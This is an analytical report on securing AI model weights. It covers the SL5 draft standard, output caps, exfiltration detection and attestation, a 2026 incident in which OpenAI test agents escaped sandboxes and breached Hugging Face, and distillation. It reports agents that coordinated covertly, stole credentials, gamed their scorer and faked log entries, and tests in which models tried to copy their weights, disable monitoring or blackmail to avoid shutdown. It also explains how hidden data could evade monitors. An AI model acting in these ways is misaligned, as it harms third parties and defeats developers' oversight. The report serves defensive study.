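In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues set out the Task Force's first draft, version 0.1, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote it as a supplement to a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, so that organisations already using the catalogue can see what is new. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. They thank contributors including OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, but note that this doesn't imply endorsement.

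The SL5 draft standard assumes an attacker from RAND's top class, with about 1,000 experts, up to $1 billion and years to work. It is intended mainly for a developer close to automating its own AI research. At that point, the draft argues, a model earns more by doing research inside the company than by answering customers, which makes strict isolation more realistic. The protected network has no connection to the outside world, so a model on it cannot serve customers over the internet. The draft therefore avoids the sceptics' hardest case, which is a model in commercial use.

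The protection works as a series of enclosures, the outermost of which is the building. All equipment on the protected network sits in "Red Zones", which follow the US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold secret material. These zones have no windows unless safety codes require them, no wireless devices, and double-door entrances that let one person through at a time. The racks that hold the most sensitive machines have metal shielding to block radio signals, because a nearby attacker can learn a lot from the signals that electronics give off.

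The network inside the building is air-gapped, meaning no cable or wireless link connects it to any outside network. It may join several sites, but only through its own encrypted links. Each link passes through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

"Weight enclaves" are smaller, separate networks inside the air-gapped one, each in a single facility. Anything that has to read the weights directly, such as training or running the model, happens in an enclave. The machines there run only code the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Most research takes place outside the enclaves. Experiments designed by a model run on confined machines in the wider network.

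The SL5 draft standard requires at least two authorized people to be present in a Red Zone at all times. Sensitive operations on the weights need two approvals, one of them from a custodian with the highest of five clearance levels. The draft suggests splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can act alone. The company itself vets people for these clearances, and the draft leaves open whether private vetting is good enough.

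Thiergart and colleagues discuss misaligned models only briefly. They call models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out "a distinct form of insider threat" and say that the defences against them "substantially overlap" with those against states. They expect later versions of the standard to include measures specific to such models, but version 0.1 has none. The threat does influence some details, such as the shielded racks. One reason they give for these is that an advanced model might learn to send messages by varying its hardware's radio emissions.

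### Capping the data that leaves

The draft's final defence against copying is a physical limit on how much data can leave a weight enclave. Hardware enforces the limit, so it holds even if an attacker controls every computer inside the enclave, no alarm goes off, and nobody knows who the attacker is.

The paper doesn't propose a number, but a rough one is easy to work out. If the weights take up one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) and the developer wants a complete copy to take at least two years, no more than about 1.4 gigabytes a day may leave the enclave. At four bytes of text per token, that is about 340 million tokens a day, which is plenty for a few thousand researchers reading answers but much less generous if AI agents do the research. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second around the clock produces 4.3 million tokens a day, so about 80 of them would use up the allowance. A larger model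 would allow a proportionally higher cap.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by processing results inside the enclave and removing the model's "thinking tokens", the working notes it writes before an answer. Safety staff may want to read those notes for signs that a model is planning something, in which case the developer would have to put the monitoring inside the enclave as well.

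A commercial service sends far too much text for such a tight cap. RAND's experts had one of their most heated arguments over whether caps are worthwhile there. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses the problem with a method that limits how much of the text can carry hidden data, without limiting the volume of text.

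The method works because a language model's answers are less random than they look. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, then uses a random number to choose one. A starting value called a seed determines the random numbers, so anyone with the same model, input and seed can repeat the calculation and get nearly the same answer. A separate, trusted server does this for a random sample of the answers that leave the data centre, and flags tokens that the model would almost never produce if it were running correctly.

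The repeated answer isn't always identical, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group their work. In the experiments, this left the next token in doubt about 2 percent of the time. An attacker who wants to avoid detection can hide data only in those tokens. Where the check would accept two tokens, the choice between them carries at most one bit, compared with about 16 bits for a free choice from the whole vocabulary.

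The researchers tested the method on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters (another word for weights). For the largest, they found that less than 0.5 percent of the traffic's capacity could carry hidden data. They then worked out what this would mean for a one-terabyte model and 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day:

Without the check: 1,000 GB ÷ 1,000 GB per day = 1 day

With the check: 1,000 GB ÷ (0.005 × 1,000 GB per day) = 1,000 ÷ 5 = 200 days

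The paper gives the daily traffic as "1000Gb", which would normally mean gigabits, but its result is correct only if the unit is gigabytes. A leading model may have more than 30 times as many weights as the largest one tested, so the 0.5 percent figure still needs confirming at that size.

The rate of false alarms is less clear. The abstract gives it as below 10⁻², or 1 percent, while the list of contributions gives it as 10⁻² percent, which is a hundred times lower. The graphs of the results use a scale in percent, which fits the lower figure, but no table confirms it. In an answer of 500 tokens, a rate of 1 percent means about five false flags, whereas 0.01 percent means one false flag in every 20 answers. A security team could investigate patterns of flags at the lower rate, but at the higher rate nearly every honest answer would contain a false flag.

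Checking takes fairly little compute, because the server can examine all the tokens of a finished answer at once instead of generating them one by one. It also needs to check only a sample of answers. If 1 percent of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one. But this protection depends on the attacker being unable to control the checking server, alter the logs, predict which answers the server will check, or send data out another way, such as through the timing of the answers.

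A follow-up, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), improves the alarm so that operators can check the evidence after every answer without the risk of a false alarm building up. On all four models tested, it quickly detected attackers who didn't know the seed, but some who knew the seed and leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token went unnoticed for at least 250 answers. At 0.03 bits per token, stealing the one-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic would take nearly three years, but stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000 tokens, or about 17 answers of 500 tokens. The method is therefore good at protecting large files but poor at protecting small secrets, such as the keys to an encrypted backup of the weights.

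Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found research ideas harder to contain than weights, because ideas also exist in documents, conversations and people's memories. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival who learns the latest techniques can therefore train a similar model far more cheaply, without access to the original. No realistic cap on outgoing data would stop a paragraph describing those techniques from getting out.

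Rinberg and colleagues also state a limit that is important for safety. Their method protects against someone who has hijacked the server, but not against a model that reveals its own weights as "intended behavior". The trusted server runs the same model, so if that model hides data in its answers, the server will reproduce them and the check will detect no mismatch. A model normally can't read its own weights file while answering, so it would first have to gain access to the file. Still, comparing the model with itself can't show whether it is trustworthy. A physical cap doesn't have this weakness, because it limits all data in the same way.

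### Hardware that unlocks weights only for approved machines

The SL5 draft calls for attestation, a process in which AI chips prove what they are before they receive anything valuable. The manufacturer builds a unique secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it records which software it has loaded and signs the record with that key. The sender checks the signature and sends the weights only if the chip is genuine and the software is on the approved list. The chip then decrypts the weights in memory that the rest of the computer can't read.

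Chips on the market don't yet do all of this. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the computer's main processor for part of their protection, and that manufacturers don't promise their chips will withstand physical attacks. Existing chips also can't reliably stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations to get data out. Because new security features take years to design, a developer that wants them in 2029 has to talk to manufacturers now. The specialists surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing, which uses the same kind of protected hardware, fourth in importance among all areas of work in AI security.

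A related product is already available in preview. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, which the company OPAQUE released in September 2026 for developers whose customers want to run a model on their own machines. The weights stay encrypted until the customer's machine proves that it meets conditions the developer approved. The machine first requests a one-time challenge from a key service, which prevents it from reusing old evidence, and then returns a signed description of its hardware and software. If any part of the description doesn't match the approved conditions, the service withholds the key. The developer can also withdraw access later.

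OPAQUE reports running this exchange on real Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware, but the public demonstration uses made-up evidence on an ordinary computer. Its 91 successful tests therefore show only that the program's logic is sound. The system also can't detect when an attacker has already extracted a chip's key, because signatures made with that key still look valid.

### Whom each control would stop

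The claim that the defences "substantially overlap" is easier to judge one control at a time, as in the table below. "Mostly" means a control blocks the main routes to theft or misuse, and "partly" means it leaves at least one obvious route open. The last column concerns leaders who use the model for a purpose they had agreed to rule out.

| Control | Outside thief | Employee | The model itself | The developer's leadership |
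|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped network | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | No |
| Weight enclaves | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Signed code only | Mostly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Two-person rules | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Partly |
| Cap on outgoing data | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | No |
| Hardware attestation | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | No, unless an outsider holds the keys |
| Staff vetting and monitoring | Partly | Partly | No | No |

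An air-gapped network keeps an outside thief from reaching the weights over the internet, so the thief needs a helper, a doctored component or a break-in. An employee can't upload the file but might carry a disk out of the building, so guards and searches still matter. A model can't carry anything, so the air gap is more effective against a model than against a person, although the model could try to persuade someone to help. The air gap doesn't stop leaders from misusing the model inside the network.

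A weight enclave adds a boundary that a thief must cross even after getting into the wider network. Most employees never work inside it because they can use the model through an interface, but the model itself starts inside. The enclave gives some protection against the model by sending its experiments to other machines, where they can't read the weights. It does nothing to stop the model from sabotaging its work or giving bad advice. Leadership decides what the enclave is used for.

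If a machine runs only code the company has signed, a thief who takes it over can't run unsigned software that copies the weights. An employee has to get such software past the reviewers, which is difficult but possible, especially for someone who knows what the reviewers tend to miss. A model that writes much of the company's software has more opportunities to try, and is more likely to succeed if the reviewer is another copy of the same model. The company's leaders control the signing process, so they can have any program approved.

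Under **two-person rules**, a thief needs two stolen passwords instead of one, though a well-funded thief may be able to get both. A disloyal employee needs an accomplice. A model can't approve its own export if both approvers must be human, but it can give both the same misleading explanation. In the current draft, two-person rules are the only control that restrains leaders to some degree, since a custodian might refuse or report an improper order. But the company appoints the custodians and decides which operations need two approvals.

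The cap on outgoing data slows a hacker stealing the weights and a model copying itself out equally. An employee could avoid the cap by carrying the weights out on a disk, particularly because large authorized transfers under the draft go on encrypted physical media. The cap doesn't affect leaders who use the model on site, and they could raise it.

**Hardware attestation.** Attestation lets only approved machines running approved software decrypt the weights. A thief, or an employee who takes a copy home, can't use the file without also extracting a key. It would also be hard for a model to run a copy of itself on an outside server, but it could still start an extra copy on the approved machines where it already runs if it can get the software accepted. Attestation doesn't constrain the company's leaders, because they choose which machines and programs to approve. That would change if a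 regulator or another outside party held some of the keys, because the company could then not run the model by itself on terms that party hadn't approved.

Staff vetting makes it harder for a foreign state to place an agent in the company. It catches some unreliable employees but misses those with a clean record and those who change after they are hired. Background checks don't protect against the model itself. The draft standard assigns a clearance level to every position, so vetting should cover executives too, but the people who vet executives also work for them.

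The air gap and the data cap are as useful against a model trying to send out a complete copy of itself as against a thief trying to steal one, which is a good reason for safety researchers to support them. They help much less against harm that a model can do without leaving. For that, a developer would need additional controls, such as monitoring what the model does inside the enclave and making sure that the reviewers of its code are independent of it. Even with these controls, Thiergart argues, no containment would hold a superintelligent system indefinitely, and containment is valuable because it gives people time to find better solutions.

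The SL5 draft does little to prevent misuse by the company's leaders. The draft lets the developer decide which models need SL5 protection, and the developer's own chief security officer or site manager certifies the building. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification provides real assurance.

### What the protection costs

Slower research is the most immediate drawback. Researchers usually work with a model interactively, writing a few lines of code, looking at the result and changing something. The draft forbids this inside weight enclaves, where every program must be tested and signed before it runs. The rule would also slow mechanistic interpretability, research into a model's internal workings that could reveal whether it is deceptive. Developers could reduce the delay by approving standard research tools in advance, but researchers often need new tools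 for new ideas.

Working conditions would change too. Thiergart warned that the strict separation of information in US secret programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, that government clearances take too long, and that few leading engineers would move to the desert to live beside a data centre. Many of these engineers are also not US citizens. The draft partly addresses these concerns by allowing secure offices in cities such as San Francisco and by using private vetting. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures with drawbacks like these, including how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to limit access to a few dozen people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

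Training across several sites may be the hardest problem. Developers want to split a large training run across data centres when a single site can't supply enough power or chips. The sites must keep exchanging updates to the weights, and a full update can be about as large as the weights. Under a cap that makes theft take two years, sending one such update would also take two years. The draft also bans direct network connections between enclaves, so anything above the cap has to travel on encrypted disks.

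Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make distributed training infeasible. They mention one speculative alternative, in which sites work separately on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and exchange disks once a day. They have also asked for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could withstand a state attacker, and say good evidence could change the requirement. Until someone provides it, a developer that wants SL5 protection during training has to do the whole run in one facility or find a way to train with very few exchanges between sites.

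## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026: the model as an insider

When the SL5 Task Force published its draft in March 2026, the threat from misaligned models was mostly theoretical. Four months later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of the company's own research network and into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a model with access to tools, so it can run commands as well as write text. The incident is good evidence that a model can act as an intruder from the inside, but much weaker evidence that a model would try to take its own weights.

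### What a model would need in order to leave

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, made the basic argument in *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (2023). A developer controls a model if it can switch the model off, restrict access to it, move it or delete it. Once a copy runs on someone else's server, the developer has to ask the server's owner for help, and the owner may not answer.

According to Leike, a model could escape by persuading an employee to copy its weights, tricking an employee into copying them, or finding and exploiting flaws in the software that protects them. It would also have to install and repair the software that runs it, but it wouldn't have to be good at AI research or know much about its own design. The ability to survive and spread on its own would matter only after it had escaped. Leike expected models to acquire that ability before the ability to escape, since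 many more people could do those tasks than could steal a model from a leading developer.

Whether a model can escape therefore depends on the company as well as the model. The model could try to influence anyone who can read the weights, so it has more potential targets if 500 employees have access than if 20 do. Leike wanted developers to test their models against their own engineers and security software, because a general test of hacking skill doesn't show whether a model could escape from a particular company's systems.

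Leike acknowledged that because tighter security stops the weaker models, any model that does get out will be more capable and can do more harm. This is a reason to combine security with work on the model's behaviour, and Leike argued that a developer whose model could leave has to show that the model wouldn't seriously try. Leike also pointed out that a person could instruct a model to copy itself out. The model would then be helping a thief, and there would be little difference between theft and self-exfiltration.

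### Insider programmes written for people

Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) applies the idea to the US government. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that an insider is anyone or anything that has authorized access and then does damage. Official US definitions include harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", so a security officer doesn't have to decide whether a model has intentions before treating it as a risk. Models already run on classified military networks, and GenAI.mil, a US military AI platform, has more than 1.3 million users. But most insider rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so the programmes that vet and monitor staff may not cover models.

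Apollo recommends testing each model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and deciding in advance what behaviour would make it lose access. These measures sensibly adapt what governments already do with people.

Apollo goes too far in calling the two risks "functionally indistinguishable". Unlike a person, a model isn't deterred by the prospect of prison, but its developer can read much of its reasoning and switch it off.

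Until recently, the evidence for the insider threat came mainly from staged scenarios. *AI safety at the frontier* (2025) describes one in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a supervisor to avoid a shutdown, and a later study that tested 16 models in several scenarios. Apollo cautions that a model may behave differently in real use. The July incident also began in a test, but the agents broke into real systems.

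### The test and the break-in

OpenAI's technical report of August 26, 2026 describes the test, ExploitGym, which contains 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and bring back a hidden piece of text, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. The agents could install software through Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's network.

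OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The agents also ran without the standing instructions that steer OpenAI's products and without the second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI already had programs that monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but it didn't run them on this test.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through Artifactory. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that most of the agents used a research model that OpenAI had trained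 for persistence and teamwork and never meant to release, while about 5 percent used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on public sale.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed, and what followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | An internal OpenAI team saw some of this |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of Artifactory and probed the research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
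| July 4–5 | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | OpenAI found the break-in, rebuilt Artifactory and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 8–10 | Reached the internet again and collected Hugging Face passwords | OpenAI reports no alert |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
| July 19 | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff stopped the test |

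At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own commands on 41 production servers and gained full control of at least one. They collected keys to cloud, database and messaging systems, copied some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions, most of which achieved nothing (Fortune, 2026). An employee who helped write the company's analysis pointed out that the agents had simulated every destructive cloud command rather than executing it.

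Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, could not yet name the attacker. The company had detected the intrusion with the help of its own AI tools and found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models on its site. This finding mattered for weight security because developers around the world download weights from Hugging Face, and an intruder who altered them could have repeated the Prime Intellect case on a far larger scale. To analyse the attack, staff first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands. Staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model.

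OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its own part in the breach on July 20, when investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

By then the agents had also gone further into OpenAI's network. On July 19 they took control of a cluster of machines that supported the sandboxes and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also created connections that may have exposed a small part of the internal network to the internet. Although these insiders were not looking for the weights, the connections could have made it easier for an outsider to steal them.

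The alert on July 19 came at 12:03 UTC. The agents read the secrets at 14:43, and staff began stopping the test at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. Under OpenAI's new rules for the most severe alerts from its reasoning monitors, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that limit, they would have paused the test about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

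### Whether the agents reached the weights

OpenAI's technical report does not state whether the agents could have reached any model's weights, whether they read them, or whether a copy left the network. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products, but that does not answer these questions.

Weights come up only in OpenAI's account of its response. By July 23 it had shut down work that used the research model and closely related models, and locked down their weights. It then moved the weights to restricted storage, removed the copies researchers had been using and began changing the encryption keys. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company is tightening access to weights generally. A careful developer would do all this with a model it no longer trusted, so these steps aren't evidence that anyone had copied the weights.

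*But have the weights left the server*, a forum post from before the technical report, demanded that OpenAI prove that no copy of the weights had escaped. Several people replied that an escape was unlikely because developers run the model on one set of servers, which hold the weights, and run the commands it issues on another. An agent that takes over a sandbox is therefore on a machine that normally holds no weights, and the servers that do hold them usually have stricter limits on outgoing data.

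This is a good reason to think the weights stayed where they were, and the size of the file is another. The largest transfer for which OpenAI gives a figure was 731 megabytes, and a two-terabyte model is more than 2,700 times as large. But these reasons only make it likely that the weights didn't leave. The agents held credentials for several internal systems by July 19, and only OpenAI's records can show what the agents reached with them. The writer's demand was reasonable, and OpenAI could have answered it in a sentence or two.

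One reply pointed out that an agent with stolen credentials could start more copies of its model on the developer's own servers. Better protection of the weights file wouldn't prevent this, and a cap on outgoing data wouldn't catch it, because the weights would never leave. OpenAI doesn't report that this happened, but it does report finding one more version of the research model still running on July 29, six days after it had supposedly shut down the whole family. OpenAI doesn't suggest that the agents had started it, but the late discovery shows how hard it is even for the owner to keep track of every running copy.

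An agent's work can also continue without anyone copying its weights. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that passed its research notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer used the notes to direct hundreds of others.

### What the agents were after

In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had been looking for solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the automatic scorer, so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out, within hours, how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the public paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

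Neither account describes the agents as trying to preserve themselves or escape from OpenAI, so the incident provides little evidence about whether models would try to leave. It is strong evidence of what they can do, because the agents found unknown software flaws, stole credentials, worked from other companies' machines and got back in after OpenAI had closed their first route. Leike's third way out requires the same skills, although the servers that hold the weights should be better defended than a sandbox.

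The agents also tampered with evidence. Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 records of agents' work and found that at least 96, roughly 7 percent, contained faked entries, in which the agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the faked entries they found were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the scorer, not human investigators. Still, an access log helps protect weights only if the model can't edit it.

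### Tests of whether a model would try

Researchers have tested the inclination to leave more directly by giving a model both a reason and an opportunity. The best-known figure, which Willison quotes in *OpenAI o1 system card*, comes from a 2024 test of OpenAI's o1. The model found memos in which its developers supposedly described it as misaligned and said a new model would replace it. In 2 percent of cases, it tried to copy what it took to be its weights over the new model. In a related test that led o1 to expect a shutdown if it acted on its goal, it tried to disable its monitoring 5 percent of the time.

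The testers had planted fake files and told o1 to pursue its goal at all costs. They were checking whether it could work out that it had to survive to succeed, not how often it would try to leave during ordinary work. In an experiment from the same period, Anthropic's Claude also sometimes tried to steal its own weights, but the setup made this artificially easy. Both results are two years old, so we can't use them to estimate how often today's far more capable models would try.

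Even a low rate is less reassuring than it sounds when a developer runs many agents. If each run independently had a 2 percent chance of an attempt, the chance of at least one attempt in 100 runs would be

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, or 87 percent.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests, and the runs weren't independent because the agents could read one another's messages. Of 533 agents active on the message board before the attack on Hugging Face, more than 90 percent joined it, often after noting in their reasoning that it went beyond their task. Others refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Testing one agent at a time would miss the effect of such messages. A better test would put groups of agents on a faithful copy of the developer's network and include a decoy weights file.

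### The case for an ordinary security failure

Some security specialists found little new in the incident. *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face* (Cardiet, 2026) describes the attack as a series of familiar steps. Elastic, which sells security software, writes that its existing detection rules look for this kind of behaviour. Cardiet works for another security vendor, Vectra AI, so both have a commercial interest in presenting the problem as one that current products can handle.

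OpenAI's account gives them some support, because it describes flaws that a careful engineer could have corrected without any theory of why models misbehave. Many agents shared the same login for Artifactory, which let them leave messages for one another. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could reach a service that did. The test also included many tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board.

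Correct settings would not have been enough, because the agents also used flaws in Artifactory that its maker didn't know about. OpenAI closed one route and brought a rebuilt Artifactory online early on July 6, but the agents were back on the internet less than two days later. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions another OpenAI model that had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Anthropic and Meta later reported that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). These other cases make one company's mistake a less convincing explanation, though they could mean that the whole industry builds weak sandboxes.

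A configuration error also explains only how the agents got out, not why they tried. The evidence points to training as the reason. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that the model had increasingly tried to probe systems outside its assigned task. Some of those attempts had earned rewards, which made the model more likely to repeat them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents.

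The sceptics are therefore right about the access controls, but the model's behaviour matters too. Most thefts by human insiders also involve a badly set permission, and investigators still ask what the employee was doing. Fixing the permission is urgent because it works immediately and against every kind of intruder. Changing the model's behaviour takes longer, but without that change each new model will keep searching for other flaws.

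### Who owned the failure

OpenAI had the information it needed before the attack on Hugging Face. On June 27, the staff who investigated the alert understood that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network, but advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. When Artifactory failed a week later, the leaders in charge of the response didn't know about this message board or understand its importance.

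The security team then treated the problem as a hacked server. It took Artifactory offline, removed the shared login, blocked the known route and reported the flaw to the software's maker. That would have been a reasonable start against an outside hacker, but the intruders were the company's own test agents. OpenAI restarted the tests on July 7, giving the models their access back within two days, whereas an employee caught with a forged administrator account would normally lose access until someone had found out why.

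The people who could have explained the agents' behaviour were outside the security team. OpenAI doesn't identify the team that saw messages and forbidden internet access in late May, and it thoroughly reviewed the models' reasoning only after the incident. So the security team was responsible for the alarms and the researchers for the likely cause, but nobody clearly had the job of connecting the two. OpenAI comes close to admitting this when it writes that such behaviour doesn't always fit "traditional safety or security incident categories".

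OpenAI's repairs cover both security and safety. On security, it is putting risky work in stronger sandboxes behind two separate layers of network controls. It has restricted internet access and begun monitoring the reasoning of all its more capable models during training and tests that involve tools. On safety, it is training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from unknown agents. A new procedure will specify which teams must respond to a misbehaving model and who may stop or restart a test. OpenAI also paused part of the training of its latest models, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold.

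OpenAI estimates that the instructions and software used in its products would cut the agents' tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold, and that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. These are OpenAI's own preliminary results, and it improved the monitoring with knowledge of this incident, so the monitoring may work less well on a different one.

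Outside checks were limited. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's main findings, but it was working for OpenAI's side. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. They had access to extensive evidence about how the agents behaved and reasoned, but the agreed scope excluded how far the break-in had gone and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, so it wasn't their job to establish whether the agents had reached any weights. The Alabama attorney general's office has subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident and, unlike investigators OpenAI invited, can demand answers.

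## Claude Mythos and distillation: losing a capability while the weights stay put

A developer can lose control of its model's capabilities even if nobody copies the weights. In April 2026, a small group turned out to be using Claude Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model, without permission. The same year, Anthropic and three US agencies accused Chinese companies of training their models on answers from American models.

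### A contractor's login

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and kept it off general sale because of its skill at hacking, as The Next Web reported. About 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, received early access to test and secure their own systems.

Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), one of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials. Details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training start-up, helped the group find the model.

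Anthropic said the reported access was through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems, and nobody reported that the group had taken any weights. Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the result of its investigation.

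The group could put questions to Mythos and use the answers. The group couldn't edit the weights, so any refusals Anthropic had trained into the model still applied, and it would lose access as soon as someone closed the account. The account check failed because the login belonged to an authorized user. It is harder to tell which filters were running. OpenAI switched its filters off for its July test to measure its models' full ability, and a contractor that evaluates models may need a similar arrangement.

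Monitoring had mixed results. The group reportedly avoided hacking tasks so that nobody would notice it, whereas a thief running a private copy would not have been monitored. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, also reports no malicious cyber activity on Mythos. But monitoring didn't lead to the group's quick removal. Bloomberg's source said the group had been using the model regularly in the two weeks since the announcement.

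Most controls against copying would not have helped. A cap on outgoing data wouldn't have slowed people who only wanted the model's answers, and hardware attestation would have passed because the machines and software were approved. An air gap would have kept out the group, but also the organisations Anthropic wanted to help. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the intruders had needed only "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess". The remedies are also simple, such as tying each login to a particular device and checking how suppliers' staff use their access. A security standard limited to the developer's own network would not cover this case.

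### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can also distill a developer's model if it can get enough of that model's outputs.

The competitor sends the teacher a large number of questions and saves the answers. It then adjusts the student's weights so that the student becomes more likely to give the same answers. For a question *x* and an answer made up of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training reduces the quantity

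L = −Σ ln p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. A token that the student considered only 10 percent likely adds 2.3 to the total, and one it considered 90 percent likely adds 0.1. The student therefore changes most where it disagrees with the teacher.

A teacher's written reasoning is especially valuable because it shows the student how to reach an answer. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts, and the grades serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek using Claude in this way.

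The student doesn't receive the teacher's weights or architecture, and it learns less about subjects the questions didn't cover. But general reasoning carries over from one subject to another. Anthropic found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the collected answers contain little about either subject. A developer therefore can't keep dangerous skills from transferring just by blocking dangerous questions.

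Controls on outgoing data are nearly useless against distillation. If 16 million answers average 1,000 tokens each, at four bytes per token, they total 64 gigabytes, about 3 percent of the size of a two-terabyte weights file. A data centre that sends out 100 billion tokens a day would produce that much text in under four hours. The method that Rinberg and colleagues developed to find weights hidden in answers would also detect nothing, because these are the answers the model is supposed to give.

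### The accusations and the replies

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that spread the requests over many accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven companies and reporting much higher counts.

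| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
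| SenseTime | Not named | No count |

The columns cover different periods, so they don't give a growth rate. Better detection may also account for part of the increase. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reported a count of 28.8 million for Alibaba from April 22 to June 5. Either Alibaba greatly increased its requests after that, or Anthropic later traced more accounts to it.

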